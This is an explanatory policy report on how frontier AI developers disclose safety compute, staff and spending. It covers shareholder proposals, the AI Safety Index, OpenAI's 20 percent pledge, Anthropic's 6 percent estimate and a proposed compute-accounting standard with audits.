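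A request for safety figures would probably face the ordinary business objection, because managers normally decide how to divide a research budget. The shareholder would have to argue that the safety of frontier models is a policy issue too significant to leave to managers. A company could more easily portray the request as micromanagement if the shareholder asked for GPU-hours by project than for one annual figure for the share spent on safety.

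### How the SEC withdrew from the process

Before leaving out a shareholder proposal, companies used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not object. The staff stopped assessing nearly all of these requests in November 2025 and stopped responding altogether on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Governance Intelligence reports that a company planning to exclude a proposal must still notify the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy materials. But no official now judges whether the company's reasons are good, so a shareholder who disagrees may have to go to court.

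Amazon's record suggests that this matters. According to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* describes how some investors blamed three long-serving directors and campaigned against their re-election. Shareholders re-elected the whole board, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary*.

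On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. Abolition would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, no state currently requires boards to publish shareholder proposals. Microsoft has still agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

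An investor who first bought Anthropic shares in its November 2026 offering could not meet the one-year ownership requirement for filing a shareholder proposal until November 2027, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

### What shareholders have asked for

The table lists the main AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for which both the proponent and the result are public.

| Company and year | Proponent | Request | Votes in favour |
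|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on the risks of generative AI and efforts to reduce them | 17% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | SHARE | Independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Inspire Investing | Report on religious and political bias in generative AI | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Annual report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 12.4%, then 12.3% |
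| Meta, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same report | 10.2% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Group of 60 shareholders | Report on whether its checks stop customers using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | SHARE, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of ways to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% |
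| Amazon, 2026 | As You Sow | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% |

None of these proposals asks companies to disclose their safety spending, staff or compute. The data proposal comes closest, because it asks what steps the company takes to reduce the risks and how it measures whether those steps work. A company could answer both parts by describing its procedures, as developers did when the OECD asked about their investment in safety research.

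Several of the requests also have little to do with severe risks from frontier models. A report on bias or data centres could be useful to investors without revealing anything about the people who test whether a model can help make a weapon. Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the human rights proposal on 8 December 2026. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the supporters' statement from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, says this year's filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million.

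Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. A proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon received 0.001 percent support. The decline may be partly because the largest investment firms have become less interested in environmental and social proposals generally. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from environmental measures.

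### How Alphabet's board replied

Alphabet's board opposed every shareholder proposal in 2026. The board argues in the *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that the company already discloses enough and that further reports would add little. On misinformation, it cites an annual report on responsible AI and an internal team that completed more than 350 testing exercises in 2025. The number of exercises does not show how many people did the work or whether the team grew.

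In response to the data proposal, the board says that Alphabet keeps an "auditable system of record" covering all its models, applications and the workflows that produce them. The system tracks where data came from, which is different from tracking how much compute went to safety. Still, a company that already keeps central records of its AI workflows can less credibly claim that it could not sort them by purpose.

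In the dispute over the audit committee proposal, SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that works with institutional investors, said that Alphabet's board had "eliminated clear accountability" for overseeing AI risks. Alphabet replied that the full board oversees AI, with help from a risk committee it established in October 2025. Glass Lewis suggests that investors were reluctant to overrule the board without a clear problem and a sensible remedy. They might be more willing to support a request for a safety investment figure than a request to reorganise the board, because it would leave the directors' decisions in place.

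### How founders' votes limit the result

Founders control 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet, because some of their shares carry ten votes each. They can therefore defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. The founders' company has the same power over most votes at Anthropic.

The totals therefore understate support among other investors. Meta's data proposal received 10.2 percent of all votes in 2026, but *Meta AGM Results* puts support at 32.9 percent, apparently after excluding Mark Zuckerberg's shares. A board would usually take that level of support seriously.

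Founders' votes also make it easier for a company to exclude a repeat proposal. At Meta's 2026 turnout, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would have needed about 48 percent of the other votes to reach 15 percent overall. The data proposal has gone to a vote twice at both Alphabet and Meta and received less than 15 percent each time, so both companies could exclude it in 2027. Companies could exclude a proposal on safety spending in the same way, even if a large minority of outside investors supported it.

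Shareholders sometimes get results without a vote. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, withdrew AI proposals at Disney and Comcast in 2024 after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. Boards often prefer a negotiated disclosure to a public dispute, but they will have less reason to negotiate if they can leave the proposal off the ballot.

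### What private investors and lenders could demand

A private investor could make regular reports on safety resources a condition of investing, and a lender could write a similar condition into a loan agreement and treat a breach as a default. Refusing to report would hurt a company that needs the money much more than losing an advisory vote would.

The power this gives an investor depends on who else wants to invest. If the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections were raising $5 billion and had offers of $15 billion, it could turn away anyone who asked awkward questions. A lender, like a stockholder who mainly wants profit, might also accept a cut in safety compute if the cut raised revenue before the loan was due.

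Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They would have a reason to ask about a developer's safety resources if an accident or a ban on a model could cause the developer to default. A poor rating that added half a percentage point to the interest on $10 billion of debt would cost the developer another $50 million a year, a third of the cost of one unit of its compute. ESG raters, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, could treat safety resources as a measure of governance.

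### The AI Safety Index asks for a headcount

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects public evidence and sends each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then assign the grades.

One question asks companies to name their technical safety research teams, describe what each does, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Its instructions address two common problems, double counting and mixing different kinds of safety work. They ask companies to count each person only once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, from longer-term research.

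But the question does not cover money, compute or total staff, so the answers would not show what share of these a developer devotes to safety. If the invented developer replied that 150 researchers worked in such teams, that figure would also leave out most of its 400 safety staff.

Five companies returned the survey in 2026, and only Z.ai, the developer listed in Hong Kong as Zhipu, gave a number for its safety staff. It reported "10+" technical staff in a safety centre that works on immediate product safety, but gave no upper limit. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four teams and mentioned "more", and Meta named its teams without saying how many people they had. The published responses show no answer from Google DeepMind. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey.

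More companies are now willing to answer questions about safety than in July 2025, when only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu responded and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But most of those that answer still do not disclose the size of their teams.

### What a missing answer costs

None of the 37 indicators measures how many staff or how much money or compute a company devotes to safety. The closest ones cover whether a company publishes safety research and how it supports outside researchers. The experts see the survey answers alongside other evidence and decide how much weight to give each indicator, so there is no set penalty for a company that gives no headcount.

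Returning the survey is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area. If an expert weighted all ten equally, moving from the lowest to the highest mark on this one would raise the area's score by 0.43 points on a scale of 0 to 4.3. Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, so the overall score would rise by about 0.07. By comparison, the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026 was 0.27. A company that returned the survey but left out its headcount might lose less than 0.07.

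The answers can also matter indirectly, as evidence for other indicators. The Index says there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommends that the company build one. xAI could have answered that criticism with a credible headcount. But giving a number had little obvious benefit for Z.ai, which received an F for existential safety, the area that includes technical safety research. Anthropic received a D+ in that area without giving a number.

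The institute admits that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. It also says it cannot assess their investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose this information. An expert panel can judge a published safety framework fairly well but cannot infer a budget from it.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management standards. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains the scale used in an earlier round, in which a company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention that criterion's subject.

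That rule penalises silence more heavily than the AI Safety Index does. If SaferAI applied it to a criterion on safety resources, a company could not avoid a low score by leaving the subject out. But because the rating is based on documents, a developer could improve its score by promising "sufficient resources" in its framework without hiring anyone, while one with 400 safety staff would get no credit if its framework never mentioned them.

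### Why companies decline, and what might change their minds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not explain in their survey answers why they had left out staff numbers. Alphabet has given the clearest reason of any of these companies for refusing a related request, telling its shareholders that existing disclosures are enough. Anthropic has warned investors that its disclosures attract extra scrutiny, which suggests another reason. Companies may also worry that rivals will use the figures to recruit their researchers.

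Refusing to invest may be the most powerful of the three kinds of pressure, but it works only when the company needs that investor's money. A shareholder vote can embarrass a board, and at Microsoft, which no founder controls, a large enough group of shareholders could win one. A published grade can cover private companies such as OpenAI and reach customers and job applicants as well as investors, but its effect depends on whether they care about it.

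The Future of Life Institute could fairly easily increase the pressure on companies to disclose their safety resources. It could make these resources a separate indicator, ask for total research staff as well as safety staff, and give the lowest mark to any company that leaves the answer blank.

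## Figures that developers have published on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a percentage for safety compute without being required to by a law, investor or questionnaire. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to one safety problem. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research had used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week. Interpreting either number requires knowing what the company counted as safety, what total the percentage was based on, what period it covered and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

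### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It did not say how much compute it had secured, so readers could not calculate the amount.

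"Secured to date" excludes compute OpenAI bought later, which for a fast-growing company would be most of its compute. The phrase could also mean the chips OpenAI was already using or all the capacity it had under contract. Journalists interpreted the sentence in different ways. The South China Morning Post described a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described a fifth of "today's secured computing power".

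The team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said the figure could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the promised compute in the fourth year.

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier sections made the same promise when it had 100 units of compute, and its compute then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. It would have had a total of 1,500 units over the four years.

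| What the promise might mean | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Units over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 100 units, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original 100 units, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original 100 units for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

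The largest amount is 15 times the smallest. The phrase "to date" makes it unlikely that OpenAI was promising a fifth of all its compute, though many people who saw only the headline number probably assumed it was.

OpenAI also promised the compute to the alignment problem rather than to the Superalignment team. It called the team its main basic research bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so other teams' alignment work could count towards the 20 percent. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT apparently did not count, because OpenAI described it as separate.

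### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The team still had about 25 members. Six sources told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI revised the team's compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between revisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

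The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the shortage began, but Leike publicly supported part of their account. He wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", though he gave no number.

Kahn's reporting is good evidence that the team received far less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written. Other teams might have used some of the compute, and more than three of the four years remained. If OpenAI meant 20 percent every year, it kept the promise in the first year only if other teams used nearly all of that compute. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could yet say that it had failed, although disbanding the team made a later increase look less likely.

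### What the senators asked

Five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the company planned to honour the promise and, if so, what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered yes on its behalf. Altman also posted about the commitment on 1 August, according to NDTV. He introduced it with "as we said last july", but its wording had changed since that July.

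| Statement | Total | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | Its computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| OpenAI's reply, as BNN Bloomberg reported it | Its computing resources | Safety-related research | Multiple years |

Leaving out "secured to date" could make the promise harder to keep by extending it to all the compute OpenAI had acquired since 2023. The other changes would make it easier to keep. Replacing superintelligence alignment with safety-related research would let the company count much more of its existing work, and "multiple years" removes the deadline.

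The senators' question allowed OpenAI to confirm its intentions without giving the percentage. They would have learned more by asking for numbers, such as how many GPU-hours the company had used for superintelligence alignment in each quarter since July 2023, and how many it had secured by that month.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026, together with measurements of how much AI contributes to its research and how well it oversees its AI agents. Wheatley reports that the company described its methods so that other developers could make the same measurements.

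The safety figure is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. According to IT之家, the company called the figure a conservative estimate because it does not count work that improves both capabilities and safety as safety research, and it leaves out the compute used by safety classifiers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month as the 6 percent figure, says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. This is compatible with the 6 percent figure, though 6 percent might sound low in comparison, because writing policy proposals takes many people and very little compute. But nobody can check "a substantial fraction" without knowing what it is a fraction of, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent has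 a defined unit, total and period.

A single week is a poor basis for estimating a year. Suppose a developer's safety researchers use 4 units of compute every week. Safety's share is 5 percent in a week when a large training run raises research compute to 80 units, and 10 percent in a quiet week with 40 units. A developer free to choose which week to report could therefore double its published figure without changing its safety work. Anthropic described its measurements as a snapshot and expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow AI development.

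News reports also disagree about what a second number in the publication, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. If IT之家 is right, safety's share is twice as high in AI-driven research as in Anthropic's research overall. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent includes capabilities research and does not measure safety's share. EconoTimes' version seems more likely, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require knowing how much they use.

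### Converting the 6 percent to a share of all compute

Research compute excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety research must be less than 6 percent of all the compute Anthropic uses. How much less depends on research's share of the total. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 68 percent of its compute for research, including capabilities and other work. If Anthropic did the same, safety research would take 6 percent of 68 percent, or about 4.1 percent of all its compute.

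The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its last column adds 4 percent of all compute for safety classifiers, a figure also from Dean and Larsen's example.

| Assumed share of compute used for research | Safety research as a share of all compute | With classifiers added |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 68% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 8.8% |

None of these assumptions comes from Anthropic's records. Dean and Larsen's example can't confirm the 6 percent either. Non-capabilities research takes 4 of the example's 68 units of research compute, or 5.9 percent, which is so close to Anthropic's figure that Dean and Larsen may have had it in mind.

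Work that serves both safety and capabilities adds more uncertainty. If it took another 6 percent of research compute, counting all of it as safety would double Anthropic's published figure from 6 to 12 percent. If it took 20 percent, the figure would rise to 26 percent. The combined figure would be more useful than the published one to a reader who defines safety more broadly.

The conversion also gives only a percentage, so a reader would need Anthropic's total compute to calculate how many GPU-hours its safety researchers had, and its staff records to find out how many people used them.

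### Who could check Anthropic's figure

Anthropic made the 6 percent estimate itself. It plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access will be permanent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic says the evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute share.

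An evaluator with that access could sample computing jobs labelled as safety research and check what they were for. It should also sample jobs labelled as capabilities research, because Anthropic says its method understates safety's share. It could repeat the measurement in other weeks to see how much that share varies.

Such access would make the figure more credible even if the evaluators could publish only their conclusion. They might not be allowed to publish much more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of a different question, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lifland's VCAD proposal would make outside checks of compute figures a regular part of disclosure.

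### Staff and spending at other companies

Other large developers have published staff or spending figures, though often for work much broader than frontier safety. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. That would equal about 140 full-time jobs if the others spent a tenth of their time on it, or about 235 if they spent half. Responsible AI also includes subjects such as fairness, so neither total measures how many staff manage severe risks.

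Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, which together nearly doubled its size. Readers can't tell from these percentages alone how many people were on the team or whether it grew faster than the rest of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016. The hearing was about protecting children online, and Meta's count includes people who moderate posts on its social networks. Dividing the 40,000 by Meta's total staff would therefore give a safety share with almost no connection to the risks of its AI models.

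### Whether one company's disclosure encourages others

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to each other's disclosures on a different subject, how quickly their models are improving. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first long stage of training; lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

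Neither chart shows how much either company invests in safety, but the exchange suggests that one developer's disclosure can make it easier for a rival to follow. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share this kind of data. A company willing to publish its loss curve would have some trouble arguing that a single annual safety percentage was too sensitive to release. It might still be more reluctant to publish the percentage, since a low one would look bad to the public, while a falling loss curve makes the company look successful.

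### Measuring safety compute is possible, but comparing it is harder

Anthropic's estimate is good evidence that a frontier developer can sort its research compute by purpose well enough to publish a number. Models could do some of the sorting. To measure AI's role in research, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work logs, messages and documents. According to IT之家, Anthropic's model Claude analyzed how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated they were. A similar process might classify computing jobs, although outsiders would want people to check a sample of the results, because a company's own model would be making decisions about that company's safety record.

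The published numbers don't allow a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to future work on one problem, while Anthropic estimated that safety research had used 6 percent of all its research compute in a week of 2026. In the invented example, a company that gave safety 20 percent of its original compute every year would be giving it only 2.5 percent of its total by the fourth year. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes, and that comparisons between developers would need common methods and independent verification.

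These figures don't establish a trend either. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its measurements, but a second figure would be useful only if the company used the same definitions and covered a longer period, or at least explained what was running during the week it measured. Otherwise, a rise from 6 to 8 percent could mean that Anthropic had given its safety researchers more compute, that a large training run had ended, or that the company had started including classifiers in the figure.

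The four-year period of OpenAI's compute pledge ends in July 2027. By then, the company could settle most of the dispute over the pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which teams used it.

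## What standardized reporting would involve

A reporting standard would require every developer to use the same definitions, totals and reporting periods. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own. The SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost under common definitions. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) proposes similar rules for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for. The proposal does not cover safety, but safety figures also need common definitions, since a percentage means little until companies agree on what to count.

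### The choices a standard has to make

The most detailed proposal for a standard is VCAD, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Lifland made the general case for it on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later. Dean and Larsen wrote the procedure quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

| Decision | VCAD's answer | An alternative |
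|---|---|---|
| Which companies and subsidiaries? | All the compute an AI company uses | The whole parent company |
| Which unit? | GPU-hours, converted to one type of chip | Money or staff time |
| Which total? | All compute, including idle chips | Research compute |
| Which categories? | Customers, misuse classifiers, capabilities research, other research, idle | Safety work divided by type |
| Where does mixed-purpose work go? | Capabilities research | A line of its own |
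| How often? | Perhaps every two weeks | Every quarter or year |
| Who audits? | An independent third party | A government inspector |
| What is the penalty for error? | California's at first, then something stronger | Removal from a public list |

Standardized reporting would first have to define which parts of a company count as the AI developer, which can be difficult. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each frontier developer uses, but Epoch AI could not clearly separate Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory from their parent companies. It tried to exclude compute for the parent companies' core businesses, such as recommending advertisements, but was unsure how much of Google DeepMind's research supports those businesses.

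A similar problem arises because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models for their own cloud customers. Including the compute used for this could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 percent. A standard could require companies to count the compute they pay for, but that would treat the two developers differently, because Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to run Claude, while OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run its models.

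A better rule would count only the compute that a developer could move to research, since the figure is meant to show how the company divides what it controls. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier sections has 100 units of its own compute, and a cloud partner uses another 20 to run the developer's models. The 4 units used for safety are 4 percent of the compute the developer controls but 3.3 percent of the combined 120.

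### From a computing job to a category

VCAD starts with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Dean and Larsen propose that the log record each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. It would also link the job to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it. Without those links, an auditor could not trace work that agents begin on their own.

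The log for customer use would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the results. It would include the text of the exchange unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. Jobs that monitor other jobs would have their own entries, linked to the jobs they monitor.

The company would then convert the time used on all its chips to one unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each is rated to perform per second. By this method, one Amazon Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and one Nvidia GB200 as 2.53.

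These ratios can change the safety share considerably. If safety researchers use 40 hours on H100s for every 560 hours that other researchers use on GB200s, safety has 6.7 percent of the raw GPU-hours but only 2.7 percent after conversion. The ratios also depend on which measure of chip performance is used. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) mentions memory and the connections between chips as well as operations per second. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use with each report.

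Next, the company would use AI models and people to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research would include experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of this work. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary has many edge cases. They mainly want to prevent a company from classifying much of its capabilities research as something else.

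Westover and Sheffield set similar tests for their definition of capabilities research. Limiting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project. They would not worry much about projects that use very little compute. They suggest that narrow safety work could lose its exemption and count as capabilities work if the boundary proved too hard to enforce. That might be acceptable in a rule that limits capabilities research, but it would leave a report with no figure for safety investment. A reporting standard therefore needs its own definition of safety work and can't just count whatever the capabilities definition leaves out.

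Companies also need to know which line of the report should cover monitoring of their own AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, so this monitoring may use a noticeable amount of compute. The example VCAD report has a line for classifiers that check for misuse, but none for this monitoring.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a rule that would avoid most of the work of sorting safety research from capabilities research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety and publish the resulting code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid working with the company's best models and code, because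 publishing the results could reveal trade secrets. A reporting standard could include a milder version, in which companies would list what they had published from the compute they counted as safety compute.

The last step before publication is to estimate idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet in use.

### Publishing and auditing the figures

Each report would give the division of compute, explain how the company estimated and audited it, estimate the error, and describe any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. One large training run could distort a two-week figure, but a year's 26 reports would show that the change was temporary.

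The report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had placed outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If each were chosen independently, a project that used a tenth of all compute outside capabilities research would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing in a given report. A project that used a hundredth would have a 26 percent chance, but if it ran all year it would almost certainly appear in at least one report. The sample could reveal capabilities projects that the company had called safety research, but not safety research that it had counted as capabilities work, a mistake companies have less reason to make.

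Lifland would have the auditor check that the compute it can see is divided as the company reported, for instance by reading the code of sampled jobs. The auditor would also check that the company has no compute beyond what the auditor can see.

Outside estimates can help with the second task only by detecting large omissions. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The estimate based on electrical power was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, and the one based on cloud spending was equivalent to 1.64 million. They differ by about 6 percent of the total, which is more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example. An auditor would need purchase contracts and access to the company's systems to find an omission that small.

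METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had this kind of access for a different purpose. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An auditor who had to approve a report every two weeks would need permanent access.

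Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. A compute auditor should have at least that right. Redactions would also do less damage to a compute report, because the auditor could confirm the total compute used without describing the individual computing jobs.

Auditors may eventually be able to rely less on a company's own logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes network devices that would capture evidence of what the chips were doing. The company would keep this evidence and give the auditor signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match the evidence if anyone altered it. The auditor could then pick random pieces for a secure system to examine, and the system would release only the agreed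 result. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is not an expert, reports that such tools aren't ready to deploy. The first audits would therefore have to rely on logs, contracts and inspections.

### Why VCAD would begin with California's law

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where false ones can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, where a promise to follow VCAD would be enforceable without a new law. The procedure should probably go in the framework and the figures on a separate page, because a company must publish and justify any material change to the framework.

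SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size, and Dean and Larsen propose moving the reports as soon as possible to a channel with "real liability", such as financial filings or a regulation with strong penalties. OpenAI does not yet file public accounts, so only a regulation would cover every developer.

Dean and Larsen accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could misclassify work without telling them. But they expect real liability to make the figures more accurate, because a chief executive and board who might be punished for a false report would want their staff to check it first.

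Whatever the channel, the rule should distinguish a bad estimate from a false one. A company that reported 4 percent, with a likely range of 3 to 5 percent, and later found the correct figure was 3.4 percent should have to correct its report but not pay a fine. Otherwise companies would have a reason to report very wide ranges.

### Adding up the example report

In Dean and Larsen's example, 19 percent of compute goes to serving customers, 4 percent to misuse classifiers, 64 percent to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent is customer use that feeds into training. Dean and Larsen define this as part of serving customers, but the figures add up to 100 only if the 19 percent excludes it, which brings total customer use to 21 percent. A caption supports this reading because it puts capabilities work at 66 percent, which must combine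 the 64 percent with the 2 percent.

They also show the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research. Customers now use 51 percent of the compute, classifiers 11, capabilities research 19, other research 11 and idle chips 7. The remaining 1 percent is again customer use that feeds into training.

The next table treats all non-capabilities research as safety research, although some of it could be narrow product development.

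| Counted as safety | Total | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% | 22% |

Safety's share of all compute nearly triples, while its share of research compute rises about sixfold. The second increase is so large partly because research compute falls from 68 to 30 percent of the total. If the company had made the same cut to capabilities research but given all the freed compute to customers, safety's share of research compute would still have risen from 5.9 to 17.4 percent, with no increase in GPU-hours for safety. A standard should therefore require developers to report both shares, along with the number of GPU-hours.

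### What a compute figure leaves out

VCAD would not show a company's grants to outside researchers or what it pays its safety researchers, the people who protect its model weights, and the lawyers who handle compliance. A standard covering all safety investment would need matching lines for money and staff, and existing rules for measuring research offer some useful definitions.

US accounting rules count pay, equipment, contract research and a reasonable share of overheads as research expense. They exclude routine quality control and fixing faults in products already on sale. By analogy, developing a new misuse classifier would be safety research, but running one is an operating cost. A form can show both by listing running costs on a separate line outside the research total.

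The OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to research statistics, measures staff in full-time equivalents, so two engineers who each spend half their time on research count as one. It also separates research an organisation does itself from research it pays others to do. Without this separation, a developer and the university it funded could both report the same project as their own.

A separate line for grants and donations would let readers decide whether to count them as safety investment. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares. If some of those employees gave to AI safety charities, a company in Anthropic's position might want to include the matching shares in its safety total.

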